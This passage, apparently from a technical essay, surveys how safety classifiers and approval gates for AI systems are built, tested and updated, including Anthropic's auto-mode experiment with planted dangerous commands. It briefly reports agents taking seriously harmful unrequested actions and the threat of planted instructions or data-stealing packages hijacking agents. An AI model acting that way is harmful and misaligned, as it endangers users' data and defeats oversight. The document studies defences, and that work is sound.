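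Their method breaks the written standard into yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user". A language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each statement is true of an answer $c$ to a prompt $p$. The total reward is

$$R_{\text{total}}(p,c)=R_{\text{helpful}}(p,c)+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c),$$

where the weights $w_i$ make answers that follow the standard score higher than those that break it. To change the standard, engineers edit the statements, refit the weights and retrain the policy. The researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand to tune the prompts for the grading model.

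On a combined score for safety and usefulness, the method reached 97.1, compared with 91.7 for human feedback and 95.8 for training on helpfulness alone. It was about as safe as human feedback, and most of its advantage came from refusing fewer harmless requests. The method also needs a capable grader. The largest model tested judged 94% of the statements correctly, and the smallest judged 44% correctly. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that picks the five most relevant of 100 rules for each pair of answers.

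Mu and colleagues assume that the people concerned have already agreed on a standard. That is a large assumption in a warehouse where the engineer collected verdicts because nobody could write the limit down. Participants in Shankar and colleagues' study had to grade outputs before they knew their own criteria, so people may have to judge cases for a while before they can write the first version of the standard.

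### Classifiers that read the standard

Newer classifiers take the written standard as input with each case, so a change to the standard takes effect without retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models of this kind, which apply a developer's standard and return a verdict with their reasoning.

These models apply long standards imperfectly. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model was given several standards and judged a text correctly under all of them 46.3% of the time. OpenAI adds that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better than these models on complex risks, and that reading the standard for every case takes time and computing power.

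Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested models on 1,000 conversations at three levels of difficulty. The first level has about 16 independent rules per conversation. The second adds exceptions and conditions, and the third rewrites everything in invented terms that no model could know from training. To pass, a model has to name exactly the rules that the conversation violates:

| Model | Independent rules | With exceptions | Invented terms |
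|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, full standard | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, full standard | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

GPT-5.5 had the best overall score in June 2026, and stronger models have appeared since. The test is also much harder than judging whether a conversation is safe or unsafe. A model that judged each of 16 rules correctly 96% of the time, with independent errors, would get the whole list right only about half the time. Someone who only wanted to know whether a conversation broke any rule would see far fewer errors. The third row, which matters more in practice, shows that much of the smaller model's difficulty with exceptions disappeared when the researchers gave it one rule at a time with the relevant context.

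Other work tries to make such classifiers faster. *LPG* (2026) compresses the classifier's reasoning and found that classifiers that write theirs out were more than ten times slower. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) arranges standards in an editable tree. Its model finds the branch that applies, then judges the case against it, with 93.7% accuracy on 7,033 cases and an average delay of 58 milliseconds. But accurately applied standards may still be incomplete, and *ConsisGuard* (2026) warns that gaps and ambiguities can cause failures.

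### Manual approval against an automatic classifier

Anthropic's comparison of human approval with a classifier is the most direct evidence on whether to rely on people's routine verdicts. The 97% approval rate among Claude Code users is weak evidence, because a perfectly attentive user would approve even more if nearly all requests were safe. The experiment with a planted dangerous command is more informative. Anthropic's classifier, auto mode, blocked 89% of the 1,053 planted commands, while testers refused 13.6%.

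The classifier blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and testers refused only six that it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. The testers' success rate fell as sessions grew longer, but the classifier's did not.

The experiment planted only dangerous commands, so it did not measure how often the classifier blocks safe ones. Anthropic, which sells the product, designed the study. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and those who approve commands by hand may do riskier work.

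Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, commented the next day that the classifier was better than constant requests for approval but would still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic had reported that none of 720 attempts to hijack its newest models with planted instructions succeeded in auto mode, and Willison wanted more independent confirmation of this. One worry was a software package that looks like a routine download but steals data when the agent runs it. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which protects the user even when both the user and the classifier miss something.

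Auto mode already overrides some of its users' more lenient decisions. While it is on, the classifier ignores any rule a user has written that lets the agent run almost any code. It also never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, so a user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. However, after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code may return to manual approval, which was unreliable in the experiment. For high-stakes changes, Anthropic still recommends that people check the actions themselves.

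### A gate for updates

A system that learns from its judges will sometimes have to change its limit. Before a new limit replaces the old one, it has to pass a set of checks called an update gate. Loosening the limit needs a different gate from tightening it, because a limit that is too loose can lead to injuries, while one that is too strict mostly wastes time. Similarly, OpenAI often starts with stricter standards when it releases new models and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

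In the warehouse, a few new rejections could be enough to slow the robot provisionally. Before raising the limit, the engineer would require that the operator still rejects the obvious violations in the anchor set and that trials at the higher speed have gone well. About 300 passes without a near miss would give 95% confidence that near misses occur on fewer than 1% of passes.

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that chooses how to respond to drift. The program requests correct answers for a random sample of recent cases and calculates an upper bound on the current error rate. While the bound is below a set limit, the program may make simple corrections such as recalibration. When the bound exceeds the limit, the program hands decisions to a person or another fallback and prepares to return to an earlier version or retrain. Suppose it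 finds 5 errors in 100 sampled cases and the limit is 8%. A single check at 95% confidence gives an upper bound of about 10%, so the program has to hand over decisions even though the observed rate is 5%. Repeated checks need a wider margin.

The method treats the sampled answers as correct. If they came from a habituated operator, the bound would be low and the gate would open. To protect against drift in the judges, the gate therefore needs answers from careful review or from someone applying the written standard.

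Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, built a fuller maintenance procedure for classifiers that screen a language model's answers. They leave the classifier as it is and add a small model that estimates, from the classifier's internal state, whether each verdict breaks the company's written standard, and reverses those that probably do. When these estimates suggest that the incoming cases have changed, the procedure runs as follows:

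1. Label a fresh sample of cases under the written standard.
2. Retrain the small model on part of the sample.
3. Test it on cases that the training did not use.
4. Accept it if it catches nearly as many unsafe cases as before the change and blocks few additional safe ones.
5. If it fails, label more cases and try again.
6. If the labelling budget runs out, retrain the classifier itself.

They tested this by adding a new category of harm to the incoming cases, with ten runs for each of ten categories. The small model could be repaired within the budget in 79 of the 100 runs, and in 87 when only the supply of data limited the labelling. In the other runs, the engineer would have to retrain the classifier. A language model supplied the labels under a fixed standard, so the runs tested the gate on new cases but not on a new judge.

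In steps 3 and 4, the warehouse engineer would test each candidate limit on recordings not used in training. The engineer would count missed violations and needless rejections separately, so that a drop in one could not hide a rise in the other.

### How small losses add up

Each of those 100 runs covered a single change. Over many updates, a gate that allows small losses can let them add up to a large one. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) studies this problem in systems that repeatedly rewrite their own prompts. A new version must raise the average score across several task categories by at least a margin $\tau$. No category may fall more than a tolerance $\eta$ below a reference level, and the result depends on which reference is chosen.

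Suppose the reference is always the previous version, with $\eta$ at 2 percentage points and $\tau$ at half a point. The two categories are violations caught on the open floor and violations caught in narrow aisles. Each update gains 3 points on the open floor and loses 2 in the aisles, so the average rises by half a point and every update satisfies the rule. After ten updates, the open floor has risen from 60% to 90%, but the aisles have fallen from 95% to 75%.

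If the reference is the original version instead, the gate stops this sequence after a loss of 2 points. A third option uses the best level each category has reached so far, which also protects later improvements. Hamm and Zhang prove that with either fixed or best-so-far references, the total loss never exceeds

$$\eta+2\varepsilon,$$

with high probability, however many updates the gate accepts. Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the measured scores. It can be substantial. With two categories, 500 fresh test cases in each and a 1% chance of a larger error at each update, $\varepsilon$ is about 8 points, so the guarantee allows a loss of 18 points. With 5,000 cases it allows about 7.

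In simulations, comparing each version only with the previous one let one category lose up to 50 points, while comparing with a fixed reference kept losses within the bound. In a prompt-editing loop with a real language model and no check on individual categories, at least one category fell badly at some point in 13 of 30 runs while the average rose, and the loss was never visible in the final prompt. With a fixed or best-so-far reference, this happened in none of 30 runs.

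Hamm and Zhang studied updates to a model's instructions with fixed test answers, not people whose tolerance changes. The arithmetic would still apply if an engineer compared each month's speed limit only with the previous month's. If the gate lets the limit rise by 0.02 m/s a month, the limit can go from 0.70 to 0.94 m/s in a year without anyone approving a 0.24 m/s increase.

A fixed reference prevents this, but it also blocks a larger increase that good evidence supports. The engineer therefore needs a way to replace the reference, for example after successful trials at a higher speed and a review by someone other than the operator. If the reference moved automatically with every accepted update, the gate would again compare each version only with the previous one.
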